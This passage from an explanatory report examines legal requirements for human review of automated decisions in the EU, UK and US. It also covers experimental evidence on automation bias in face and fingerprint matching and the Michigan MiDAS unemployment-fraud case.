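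Article 14 requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce its text. The system must enable the people in charge to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor how it is working;
- remain aware of automation bias;
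- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

The article lists these as abilities, qualified by "as appropriate and proportionate", and does not generally require anyone to examine each output before it takes effect. An officer who watches a dashboard and can press a stop button might satisfy much of the list without opening a case file. This kind of oversight may catch a program that starts flagging everybody, but it will probably miss one innocent person who is flagged by mistake.

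The exception is Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, meaning systems that identify people from their faces, voices or gait without their active involvement. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and recording both checks in the system's logs may be enough.

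The article does not specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, 4% of false matches will get past both. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, 20% will. The rule also does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and the article gives no test for that. Police searches are among the uses where a false match does the most harm, so this exception removes much of the rule's value.

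#### Who is this person, and where is he?

Under Article 26(10), police who use remote biometric identification on recorded material to search for a particular suspect or convicted person must get authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. The authorisation must come from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. Police do not need it for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence.

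In its draft guidelines, the European Commission separates these searches by whether the police are trying to identify a person or locate a known suspect. After a stabbing, the police need no authorisation to compare the attacker's face on a security camera with a police database, but they do need it to trace a known suspect through footage from nearby stations. The distinction makes sense as a limit on surveillance, but it is weaker as protection against mistaken identity, because no judge has to approve the search that can bring someone with no connection to the crime under suspicion.

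Another part of Article 26(10) covers both kinds of search. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. Read literally, this limits the evidence police can rely on as well as the machine's role, because an officer who compares the two photographs and agrees with the match adds no new facts. The Commission's draft suggests a similar reading. In its example of police using a ranked list of candidates after a terrorist attack, police are expected to corroborate the list with other evidence.

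"Solely" also refers to evidence in Article 5(1)(d) of the Act, which bans outright any AI system that assesses the risk of someone committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Having an officer approve the prediction does not make it lawful. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* explains that the ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. For example, it would be unlawful to use software to predict that a man will launder money based solely on his age, neighbourhood and temperament, but it might be lawful to use it to help a detective assess him after a defrauded company has named his account.

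#### Why most bank software falls outside

A firm cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by having a person approve its output. An early draft of the Act would have taken into account whether the output took effect without human validation. According to *A Typology*, the drafters removed that criterion partly because firms could get round it by inserting a human intermediary. The Commission's draft guidelines follow the same approach and classify a system by its intended purpose.

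The Commission's draft comes closest to defining review when it discusses a narrow exemption for software that compares completed human decisions with past patterns. Such software may influence a decision only after "proper human review", which the Commission takes to mean one that is meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer must weigh the software's result together with the material behind the original decision, and the software must both flag the discrepancy it found and give information about it. The Act does not extend this description to reviewers in general.

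For frozen accounts, the exclusions from the high-risk class matter more. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf and not for the police, so the Commission would not class its system as high-risk law enforcement. The same reasoning applies to a bank. The class also generally excludes the detection of suspicious transaction patterns and the administrative analysis that financial intelligence units carry out on the reports they receive. Software that detects such patterns may fall inside the class, though, if it goes on to assess personal characteristics for the police. If Colin Marsh had banked in Dublin, Article 14 would probably not have applied to the program that held his payment. He would have had to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and on the EU's separate money-laundering rules about human intervention.

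The draft also excludes many investigative tools, such as software that extracts data from evidence, groups documents or reconstructs a timeline, as long as it does not evaluate how reliable the evidence is. Such software can still mislead a prosecutor, for example by leaving an alibi out of a timeline.

These readings could change. The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide.

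It is also unclear how an inspector would establish that oversight is effective. The European Parliament's timeline shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. They describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that staff have had training and that a stop button exists, but not that anybody catches errors. An experiment with real reviewers could measure whether they catch errors, but it would be much more expensive and the results might apply to only one setting.

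### Britain: meaningful involvement

British law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The definition comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote the UK's version of Article 22 with effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. A British bank may now automate most significant decisions about its customers if it informs them, hears their side, and lets them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

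The statute does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, proposes a test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to change it. She should be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and should consider the data behind the decision. She must review every decision, because spot checks leave some people with no review. Designing the software or entering the data does not count as meaningful review.

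Human involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. On this view, a freeze that software imposes overnight remains solely automated even if an analyst confirms it the next morning. The ICO gives an automatic freeze on a bank account over possible fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. The bank may still impose such a freeze, but it must then provide the safeguards, and telling the customer about the decision may be difficult under the tipping-off rules.

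Parliament dealt with that problem directly for the police. The *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, uses the same definition for law enforcement and gives people the same four safeguards. A force can dispense with them where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This resembles the staged model, in which the machine acts first and a person reviews the decision afterwards. But the exemption is not limited to mild or reversible steps, and the Act sets no fixed deadline for the review. Other law supplies some of the missing limits. For example, an arrest without a warrant still requires an officer with reasonable grounds for suspicion.

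With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring whether a particular kind of involvement counts as meaningful. This power could settle doubtful cases quickly, but it could also allow a nominal check to count as meaningful in law.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In an audit toolkit, *Human review*, the ICO recommends manageable caseloads, independent reviewers, and a log of every override with the reasons for it.

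### The United States: rules for federal agencies

Congress has passed no general equivalent of Article 22. The nearest federal rules are instructions from the White House to its own agencies. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. As in the Commission's draft, human oversight alone does not take a system out of the category.

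Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, and train its operators to interpret and act on its output. They must also provide suitable human oversight where practicable and, when appropriate, give people harmed by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using noncompliant systems.

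"Principal basis" serves much the same purpose as "draws strongly" in *SCHUFA* and is about as vague. An agency that describes a face match as one lead among several may conclude that the rules don't apply. The memorandum sets no minimum for the evidence a reviewer must consider and no deadline for the review. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

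The instructions bind the FBI but not city police departments or private banks. For most people arrested in the United States, protection against a bad match comes from state and local rules and from the constitutional requirement of probable cause.

### Borderline cases

An officer who approved each of the invented bank's 10,890 flags after ten seconds would finish in about 30 hours, while twenty-minute reviews would take about 3,600. None of these rules makes a ten-second review unlawful in itself, and ten seconds can be enough to see that two photographs show different people. But it is rarely enough to consider the data behind a flag, which both the European guidelines and the ICO's test call for. The officer's formal power to reject a flag would not make this human review if he never had time to find a reason to use it.

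His approval rate alone doesn't show whether he reviewed the flags carefully. If the software's precision were 99%, fifty flags in a row would all be correct 61% of the time, so a careful reviewer could easily approve all fifty. At the invented bank's precision of 8.3%, the chance that even three in a row are all correct is about 1 in 1,800. A regulator who sees that an officer approved everything therefore also needs to know how often the software is right. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that regulators can see procedure, such as whether a firm has assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person can really override the output.

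Other arrangements turn on different facts. No court has ruled on these exact cases, so the answers below are inferences from the texts.

| Arrangement | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| An analyst checks one freeze in twenty before it takes effect | The other nineteen are solely automated |
| Software freezes an account at night and an analyst confirms it in the morning | Solely automated in Britain, because the review came after the effect |
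| A bank almost always follows a vendor's fraud score | The score may itself be the decision under *SCHUFA* |
| A program blocks payments to accounts that a court has listed | Probably not a machine's decision in Britain, because it only applies a rule that people have set |
| Two officers separately confirm a match from the same two photographs | Meets Article 14(5), but may not be enough for an arrest under Article 26(10) |

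The fourth case is difficult. The ICO's draft treats software that merely applies a simple, pre-set rule as carrying out a human decision. But applying a bank's rule against several deposits of $3,000 within 15 days leads to a judgment about the customer, even though people wrote that rule in advance too. The more a fixed rule is used to infer something about a person, the weaker the argument that a human has already decided that person's case.

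A conscientious reviewer can also meet the legal test and still be unable to catch the error. Suppose that an analyst spends twenty minutes on Marsh's account, understands the software, has full authority to release the money and reads everything the bank holds. Her involvement is meaningful by the ICO's criteria. But the bank's records don't mention the van, so she freezes the account. Chatham House lists the reviewer's access to information that does not come from the AI among the conditions for effective human control. The European guidelines' phrase "all the relevant data" could support a duty to look for such information, but neither the guidelines nor the ICO's draft expressly requires her to make a phone call.

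## Automation bias: what experiments show about reviewers

A reviewer can also follow the software even with the decisive fact in front of her. Suppose Colin Marsh had sent the bank the invoice for his van, and the analyst froze his account anyway because the program had given the payment a score of 0.98. Strictly speaking, automation bias means following the software, or overlooking something it failed to flag, despite available evidence like that invoice. Most recent experiments relevant to police work test for it with photographs of faces.

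### Bias, complacency and plain difficulty

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, as the analyst does when she freezes Marsh's account. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks something because the software did not point it out. If a language model leaves an alibi out of its summary of a case file, a prosecutor who has the whole file may never look for it. Reviewers of flags mostly risk errors of commission, because they see only the cases the software has picked out, but an omission like the missing alibi would hurt an innocent person just as much.

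Complacency, a failure to check because the machine has usually been right, can also produce the same wrong decision. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, describe how people who trust a system too much leave decisions to it and stop noticing its mistakes. A complacent analyst never opens Marsh's invoice, while one with automation bias may read it carefully and still give the score too much weight. In practice the two overlap, and an observer who sees only the frozen account cannot tell them apart.

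Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, wherever the belief came from. An analyst convinced that tradesmen launder cash might dismiss the invoice as a forgery even if no program had scored the payment. Sometimes the evidence does not reveal the error to anyone, so even a careful, independent-minded reviewer may confirm a false match between two strangers who look very alike.

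Reviewers may err because the task is hard or because they defer to the program, and these failings need different remedies. Hiding the program's score would not help a reviewer who cannot tell two faces apart. Researchers can separate the two causes by showing people the same cases with and without the program's verdict. Any errors people make without the verdict must come from the task itself.

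### False matches that reviewers cannot see

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how hard it is to detect false face matches, separately from automation bias. They ran four commercial face-matching programs on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people, which gave nearly nine million comparisons, and selected pairs of different people whom the programs had scored as very similar. They then asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge twelve pairs each, nine of which showed different people, on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The volunteers had no time limit and never saw a program's verdict, so they could not defer to one.

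An operator who wants fewer false matches can raise the threshold, the minimum similarity score for a match. Edakoth and colleagues sorted the false matches into three bands by the strictest threshold they would pass. Pairs in the lowest band would pass a threshold that wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of different people, but would fail a threshold that wrongly matches one in 10,000. Pairs in the highest band would pass even a threshold that wrongly matches only one in 100,000. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band and 21% of those in the highest.

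Volunteers might accept more false matches simply because they have become readier to say "same". To separate that readiness from the ability to tell pairs apart, psychologists calculate sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The calculation assumes that every pair gives the viewer some impression of similarity. The impressions form one bell curve for pairs that show the same person and another for pairs that show different people, and d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

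d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. The volunteers accepted 67% of the true matches, which gives a z of 0.44, while z is about −1.37 for 8.5% and about −0.8 for 21%. Sensitivity (d′), which is 0 for guessing, therefore fell from 1.81 in the lowest band to 1.70 in the middle and 1.24 in the highest. A viewer who leans towards neither answer would be right about 82% of the time at 1.81 and 73% at 1.24.

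Raising a face recognition program's match threshold leaves errors that are harder to catch. It first removes false matches between people who look only roughly alike, which a person would also have caught. The remaining false matches are between people whose faces the program can barely distinguish, and humans often struggle with the same pairs.

A strict threshold still protects far more people than a loose one, although reviewers are less likely to clear the few people it wrongly matches. Among a million pairs of different people, a threshold of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers like these volunteers would accept around 85. A threshold of one in 100,000 produces ten, of which they would accept about two. In a large database, even a stricter threshold produces false matches. At one in a million, a search through ten million photographs of other people would produce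 about ten, all of them harder to tell apart than any pair in the experiment.

The volunteers' sensitivity also depended on the program. The four programs had comparable accuracy, but in the highest band sensitivity ranged from 1.06 on one program's false matches to 1.44 on another's. A police force that chose a program by its accuracy score would not learn which program's mistakes its officers can catch most easily.

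The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, and Edakoth and colleagues warn that this may have led the volunteers to expect that answer. The researchers picked the most similar pairs in each band, which made the false matches somewhat harder to spot than average. But all the photographs were sharp, well lit and taken from the front, while police often start from a blurred still, which is harder to compare.

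### What the machine's verdict adds

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), participants judged pairs of faces labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". Most labels were correct, but in all three experiments people did worse on the pairs with wrong labels. They followed the labels even when told to ignore them. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants who had just completed a round with only correct labels made more errors when wrong ones appeared, which looks like complacency developing within a single session.

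Fysh and Bindemann suspected that the labels drew people's attention away from the faces. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested this on 376 volunteers, 33 of whom were later excluded for failing to match the faces of celebrities. One group judged twelve pairs of faces without any labels. A second group read that a computer had already judged each pair, and a third group read that a person had. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of the volunteers in those two groups and "different people" for the other half, so the labels contained no information about the right answer.

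Volunteers accepted 19% of the false matches when there was no label, 25% when the label read "same person" and 17% when it read "different people". Sensitivity, the ability to tell matches from non-matches, was 1.39 without a label and 1.24 with the label "same person", a difference that could be due to chance. But the "same person" label clearly lowered the criterion, the degree of resemblance that volunteers required before saying "same". This is close to a pure case of automation bias, except that labels from a person had the same effect as labels from a computer. The effect was the same even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than said they distrusted a computer's (8%).

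An algorithm's verdict seems to influence people more when the task is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people moved further towards the algorithm's answer when masks covered part of the faces. Difficulty can therefore increase deference to the algorithm, which is a separate cause of error.

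To show how much harm the label could do in practice, the table applies the volunteers' acceptance rates to 100 true matches and 500 false ones. This ratio is based on the EU's figures on airline passengers, which suggested that at most one match in six was correct.

| Experiment and condition | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edakoth and colleagues, lowest band, no verdict | 67% | 8.5% | 61% |
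| Edakoth and colleagues, highest band, no verdict | 67% | 21% | 39% |
| Howard and colleagues, no label | 70% | 19% | 42% |
| Howard and colleagues, label "same person" | 72% | 25% | 37% |

The experiments used different faces, so only comparisons within an experiment are fair. The label lowers precision by about six percentage points, while moving from the easiest false matches to the hardest lowers it by 22. Removing automation bias would therefore leave most of the problem in place. Review still more than doubles precision in every row, even though the volunteers were untrained. Precision does not reach the 66.7% that a freeze required in the earlier example in any row, so even the best of these reviews would need corroboration from something other than the two photographs.

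### When the aid is better than the reviewer

The labels in the 2020 experiment were right half of the time. Modern programs are right much more often, so a reviewer can go wrong by trusting them too little. In five experiments published in 2023, Carragher and Hancock compared people's face-matching results with and without a simulated aid. Carragher and colleagues later reanalysed the answers of 101 participants, who judged 75.8% of pairs correctly alone and 85.0% with an aid that was right on 97.6% of pairs. A person who accepted every verdict from the aid would have made two mistakes in 84 pairs. The average participant with the aid made about thirteen, by overruling correct verdicts and failing to catch wrong ones.

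In a further experiment with 160 participants, Carragher and colleagues found that people with more trust in automation, relative to their own ability, gained more from the aid. Trust improves a reviewer's results when the system is reliable, so an agency that only teaches its staff to distrust the system could make them less accurate.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They judged whether the faces matched, learned an automated aid's verdict, and then answered again without seeing the faces. They knew that the aid was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the aid's. On the pairs that the aid got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% of its starting level in the ten-second condition and by about 45% in the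 two shorter ones. The difference between the conditions was not statistically significant, but the aid made only two errors in each, too few to rule out an effect of time pressure.

Participants were more likely to switch to the aid's wrong answer when they were less confident in their own. Those who had described their first answer as a guess switched in 33% of cases, compared with 6.7% for those who had said "definitely".

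These people may not have been biased. If a person is right 65.3% of the time, the aid is right 92.3% of the time and their errors are independent, the aid is correct in about 86% of their disagreements. With the photographs gone and no other evidence available, a sensible person should usually switch to the aid's answer. Following an accurate aid is automation bias only if the reviewer disregards evidence that should have changed her mind.

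Following the aid can be a mistake in enforcement. Most of these experiments use about as many true matches as false ones, but true matches may be much rarer in enforcement. Suppose that the aid is right on 92.3% of both kinds of pair but only one pair in 100 shows the same person. Then only about 11% of its "same" verdicts are correct. An officer who has heard that the aid is "92% accurate", and has found this true in training on balanced examples, would accept the wrong 89% as well.

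What reviewers believe about a program's accuracy affects how they use it. Kokje and colleagues gave 94 students the predictions of a real face-matching program that was right about 93% of the time. In one part of the experiment they described it as 95% accurate, in another as 70% accurate, and in a third they gave no figure. When the program was wrong, the students' odds of answering correctly were about 44% higher if it had been described as 70% accurate rather than 95%, but with the lower figure they also gained a little less from its correct predictions. A police force could give its officers a truthful version of the same warning by telling them what share of the program's matches in real searches are correct.

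### Searching a list of candidates

In a police search, the order of the candidate list and the scores beside the names can also influence a reviewer. The best evidence on order is old and comes from fingerprints. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, studied 23 qualified fingerprint examiners who believed they were doing ordinary casework. For each of 160 marks of medium or low quality, the researchers prepared lists of ten or twenty candidates from an automated search. They left the matching print out of most lists and, in the rest, placed it at or near the top or bottom.

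The examiners were more likely to identify the wrong print when it was near the top of the list, even when the right one appeared further down. The position of the true match also affected whether they missed it, particularly when they spent little time on the comparison. Such a miss is at least close to an error of omission, because the examiner overlooks a print that the system ranked low. The similarity scores had little effect. Automation may not be the only cause of the position effect, since people tend to favour the first option in many kinds of list, including randomly ordered ones.

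In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested the effect of confidence scores in a mock police search for a robber. The 149 participants, recruited online, saw a picture of a perpetrator from a real case next to three lookalikes who were presumably innocent. Each lookalike was randomly given a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar to the perpetrator, at 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 7, against 3.2 for the face with the lowest. But the score did not change whom they identified as the perpetrator. The three candidates received 34.5%, 31.8% and 33.6% of the identifications.

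In a second search, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with a randomly assigned fact about each man, and these facts did affect whom participants identified. The man who had supposedly committed similar crimes received 51.2% of the identifications, against 26.2% for a man who was in prison at the time of the robbery and 22.6% for one who had served in the Coast Guard. Psychologists call the influence of such irrelevant facts contextual bias. It is related to confirmation bias and can occur without a machine, but a search program that prints a criminal record beside each face can cause it. The effects of scores and biographies are hard to compare because all the faces in the first search were white and all those in the second were Black. Most participants also failed a check of whether they had noticed the details, which may have weakened both effects.

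In the search with scores, 74% of participants accused one of three innocent men, when the correct answer was "none of them". This error rate has nothing to do with either bias and is perhaps more worrying.

In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) copied the system that the Italian police use, which returns fifty candidates from a database of more than ten million images. They asked 180 non-experts to study a face for five seconds and then look for it in a list of fifty. Half of the lists did not contain it. Some participants saw similarity percentages, others saw them with an instruction to ignore them, and the rest saw none. The percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy.

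The layout did affect errors. When the target was absent, participants wrongly picked someone from 28% of the lists shown as a grid of faces and from 41% of those shown four faces at a time. Percentages may also increase false picks in some layouts. Among people who saw one face at a time, the rate of false picks was 24% without percentages, 44% with them, and 52% with percentages and an instruction to ignore them. But each of these groups had only twenty people, and the pattern across layouts was not statistically significant. The task also relied partly on memory, although participants could call up the target face again to compare it directly, as an Italian officer can.

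Together, these results suggest that a plain verdict sways people more reliably than a number does, and research on one-to-one matching supports this. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) studied aids for catching the rare impostor. Kokje and colleagues report that its participants were more biased by a verdict of match or mismatch than by a similarity rating. However, the rating did not make them more accurate.

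### Evidence against a general deference to machines

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert giving the same advice. If they deferred to machines as such, they should have followed the algorithm more. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Each time, participants received a prediction that conflicted with other warning signs, and the researchers varied whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

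In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, again regardless of whether a person or an algorithm gave it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, the effect may return as memories fade. But officials may also be less prone to it in general, and one experiment is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

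These results agree with the 2020 face experiment, in which human and computer labels had equal influence. They weaken the claim that people are especially deferential to computers, but they do not show that reviewers resist advice. For Marsh, it makes little difference whether the analyst would have deferred to a colleague just as readily. A second human opinion can therefore mislead a reviewer in the same way if she sees it before forming her own.

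Reliance on AI advice also varies with people's experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave an identification task in a national-security setting to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. If the same pattern holds for police officers, a short introductory course could leave them more likely to trust AI too much than no course at all. But the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training.

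### When two judgments are better than one

In most of these experiments, a person sees the machine's answer and then decides. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) examined a different arrangement, in which the person and the machine rate each pair of faces separately and a formula averages their ratings. The study used 84 pairs and the ratings of 73 people, including 27 professional forensic face examiners and 32 students.

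The study measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a judge will rate a randomly chosen pair showing the same person as more similar than a randomly chosen pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The machine scored 0.947. Averaging two judges' ratings improved on the better judge only when their accuracies were fairly close. A person could score as low as 0.855, which is 0.092 below the machine, and still improve the result, but most people who scored lower than that only added noise.

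When Phillips and colleagues paired every person with the machine, about a quarter of the pairs did worse than the machine alone. The worst pair scored 0.874. When they instead averaged the machine's answers only with those of people within the useful range, and used the machine's answers alone for the rest, the mean rose from 0.962 to 0.969 and no result fell below the machine's own. The useful range depends on the test. It was about twice as wide on a second set of faces, with a different machine and 184 people.

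The arrangement requires someone to measure each reviewer's accuracy beforehand, and the reviewer to record a judgment before seeing the machine's. Police rarely meet these requirements. The reviewer also has no veto, because averaging can let a high-confidence machine judgment override an officer's doubts. That may be the best policy for accuracy, but it is not human review.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. They fell short of the better one by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. Compared with the better one alone, working together tended to reduce accuracy on decisions and improve results on creating content.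 It also improved results when the person alone was better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better.

That average covers experiments up to 2023, and the systems have improved since. If the pattern holds, the combination will do worse than the machine alone more often as systems improve, because fewer people will outperform the machine. But the meta-analysis measures overall accuracy, which usually counts a missed criminal the same as a false accusation. An agency may accept more missed criminals to prevent false accusations. Even the volunteers who saw the misleading label "same person" rejected three-quarters of the false matches.

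### How far volunteers stand in for investigators

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. This may matter less for ability than one would expect. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) compared students with passport officers who checked about sixty candidate lists a day. Untrained participants made errors on more than half of the lists, and the officers did no better than the students. Officers probably learn little from daily practice if nobody tells them which decisions were wrong.

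Specialists did better than students on a similar test with candidate lists. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, recorded scores of 69% for forensic face examiners and 46% for students. Seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces, scored 76%. Results from volunteers therefore apply better to an ordinary detective who checks a match at her desk than to a forensic examiner who compares ears and scars for weeks.

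Skill does not necessarily protect against bias. The order of the list affected the fingerprint examiners in the 2011 study even though they were qualified to testify in court. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2019 experiment in which misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it influenced students. They also note that professional face examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which would give an innocent suspect some protection.

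The stakes also differ, because a volunteer who accuses the wrong man loses nothing and the man is not arrested. A detective may take more care because the consequences are real, or less because she wants to close the case, and the face experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. They also did not test bank analysts on payment alerts, where a reviewer reads records instead of recognising faces, a skill everyone practises from birth.

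The largest difference is that the volunteers could only look at the pictures and, in some experiments, the machine's answer, while a detective can also check an alibi. That check could expose a false match even when the two faces look alike.

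## How human review has worked in real agencies

Staff at Michigan's unemployment office could phone an employer, ask for a payslip or speak to the person the software had flagged, but the office's rules largely determined the outcome before staff reviewed the case.

### Michigan's fraud software

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) decide fraud cases on its own. The agency was short of money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

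MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what people had said when they claimed benefits. If the two did not match, it flagged the claimant and sent a questionnaire. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If they did not reply, the rules required a finding that they had deliberately misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even for a claimant who said the mistake was unintentional. The program could not determine whether anyone had meant to deceive.

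The program's arithmetic caused some of the mismatches. Benefits depend on what a person earns each week, but MiDAS averaged a whole quarter's wages and assigned that average to every week. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. She truthfully reports no earnings for those eight weeks, but the program assigns her $500 for each, so she appears to have hidden $4,000.

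Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency charged her $24,530 for that period, including an $18,824 penalty. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her claim may not have been accurate either. But pay that was identical to the cent for thirteen weeks should have made a reader suspect that the figure was an average.

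After a finding of fraud, claimants had 30 days to appeal. MiDAS then issued a bill for the overpayment, plus interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If claimants did not pay, MiDAS triggered the interception of their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their pay. Several of those who sued said they learned of the accusation only when money disappeared or a bill arrived, because the notices had gone to old addresses or online accounts they no longer checked.

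According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He appealed in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, while the appeal was still unresolved. In September it declared its own findings "null and void". He got his money back, but his right to a human review had not stopped the agency from taking it before the review was finished.

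### What the two error rates compare

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from the state's first, partial re-examination of the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the figure, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the underlying count of 20,965 wrong findings out of 22,427. Writers often compare the 93% with a 44% error rate for cases in which staff took part, but that rate comes from the final review.

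The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results of the review, which covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed.

| How the agency reached its finding | Cases | Reversed on review | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
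| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |

If the 40,195 cases include the first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining automated cases. The 85% figure comes from the agency's review of its own decisions, so it is hard to dismiss as an exaggeration by critics.

A reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. In most reversals, the agency said, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, the agency withdrew the finding because it could not prove it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement. Findings based on averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in that group. The US Department of Labor had disallowed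 averaging, so reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which many employers were slow to do.

Human review probably does not account for the whole difference between the 85% error rate without it and the 44% rate with it. If the two groups of cases were alike to begin with, 15% of the flags sent to investigators were also correct. To raise that share to 56%, the investigators would have had to reject about 86% of the false flags while keeping every correct one. People who make phone calls and read payslips could do that, but the court's account of the investigators' work makes it unlikely. Staff who decided a fraud case applied the same decision rules as the software, including the rule that silence meant fraud.

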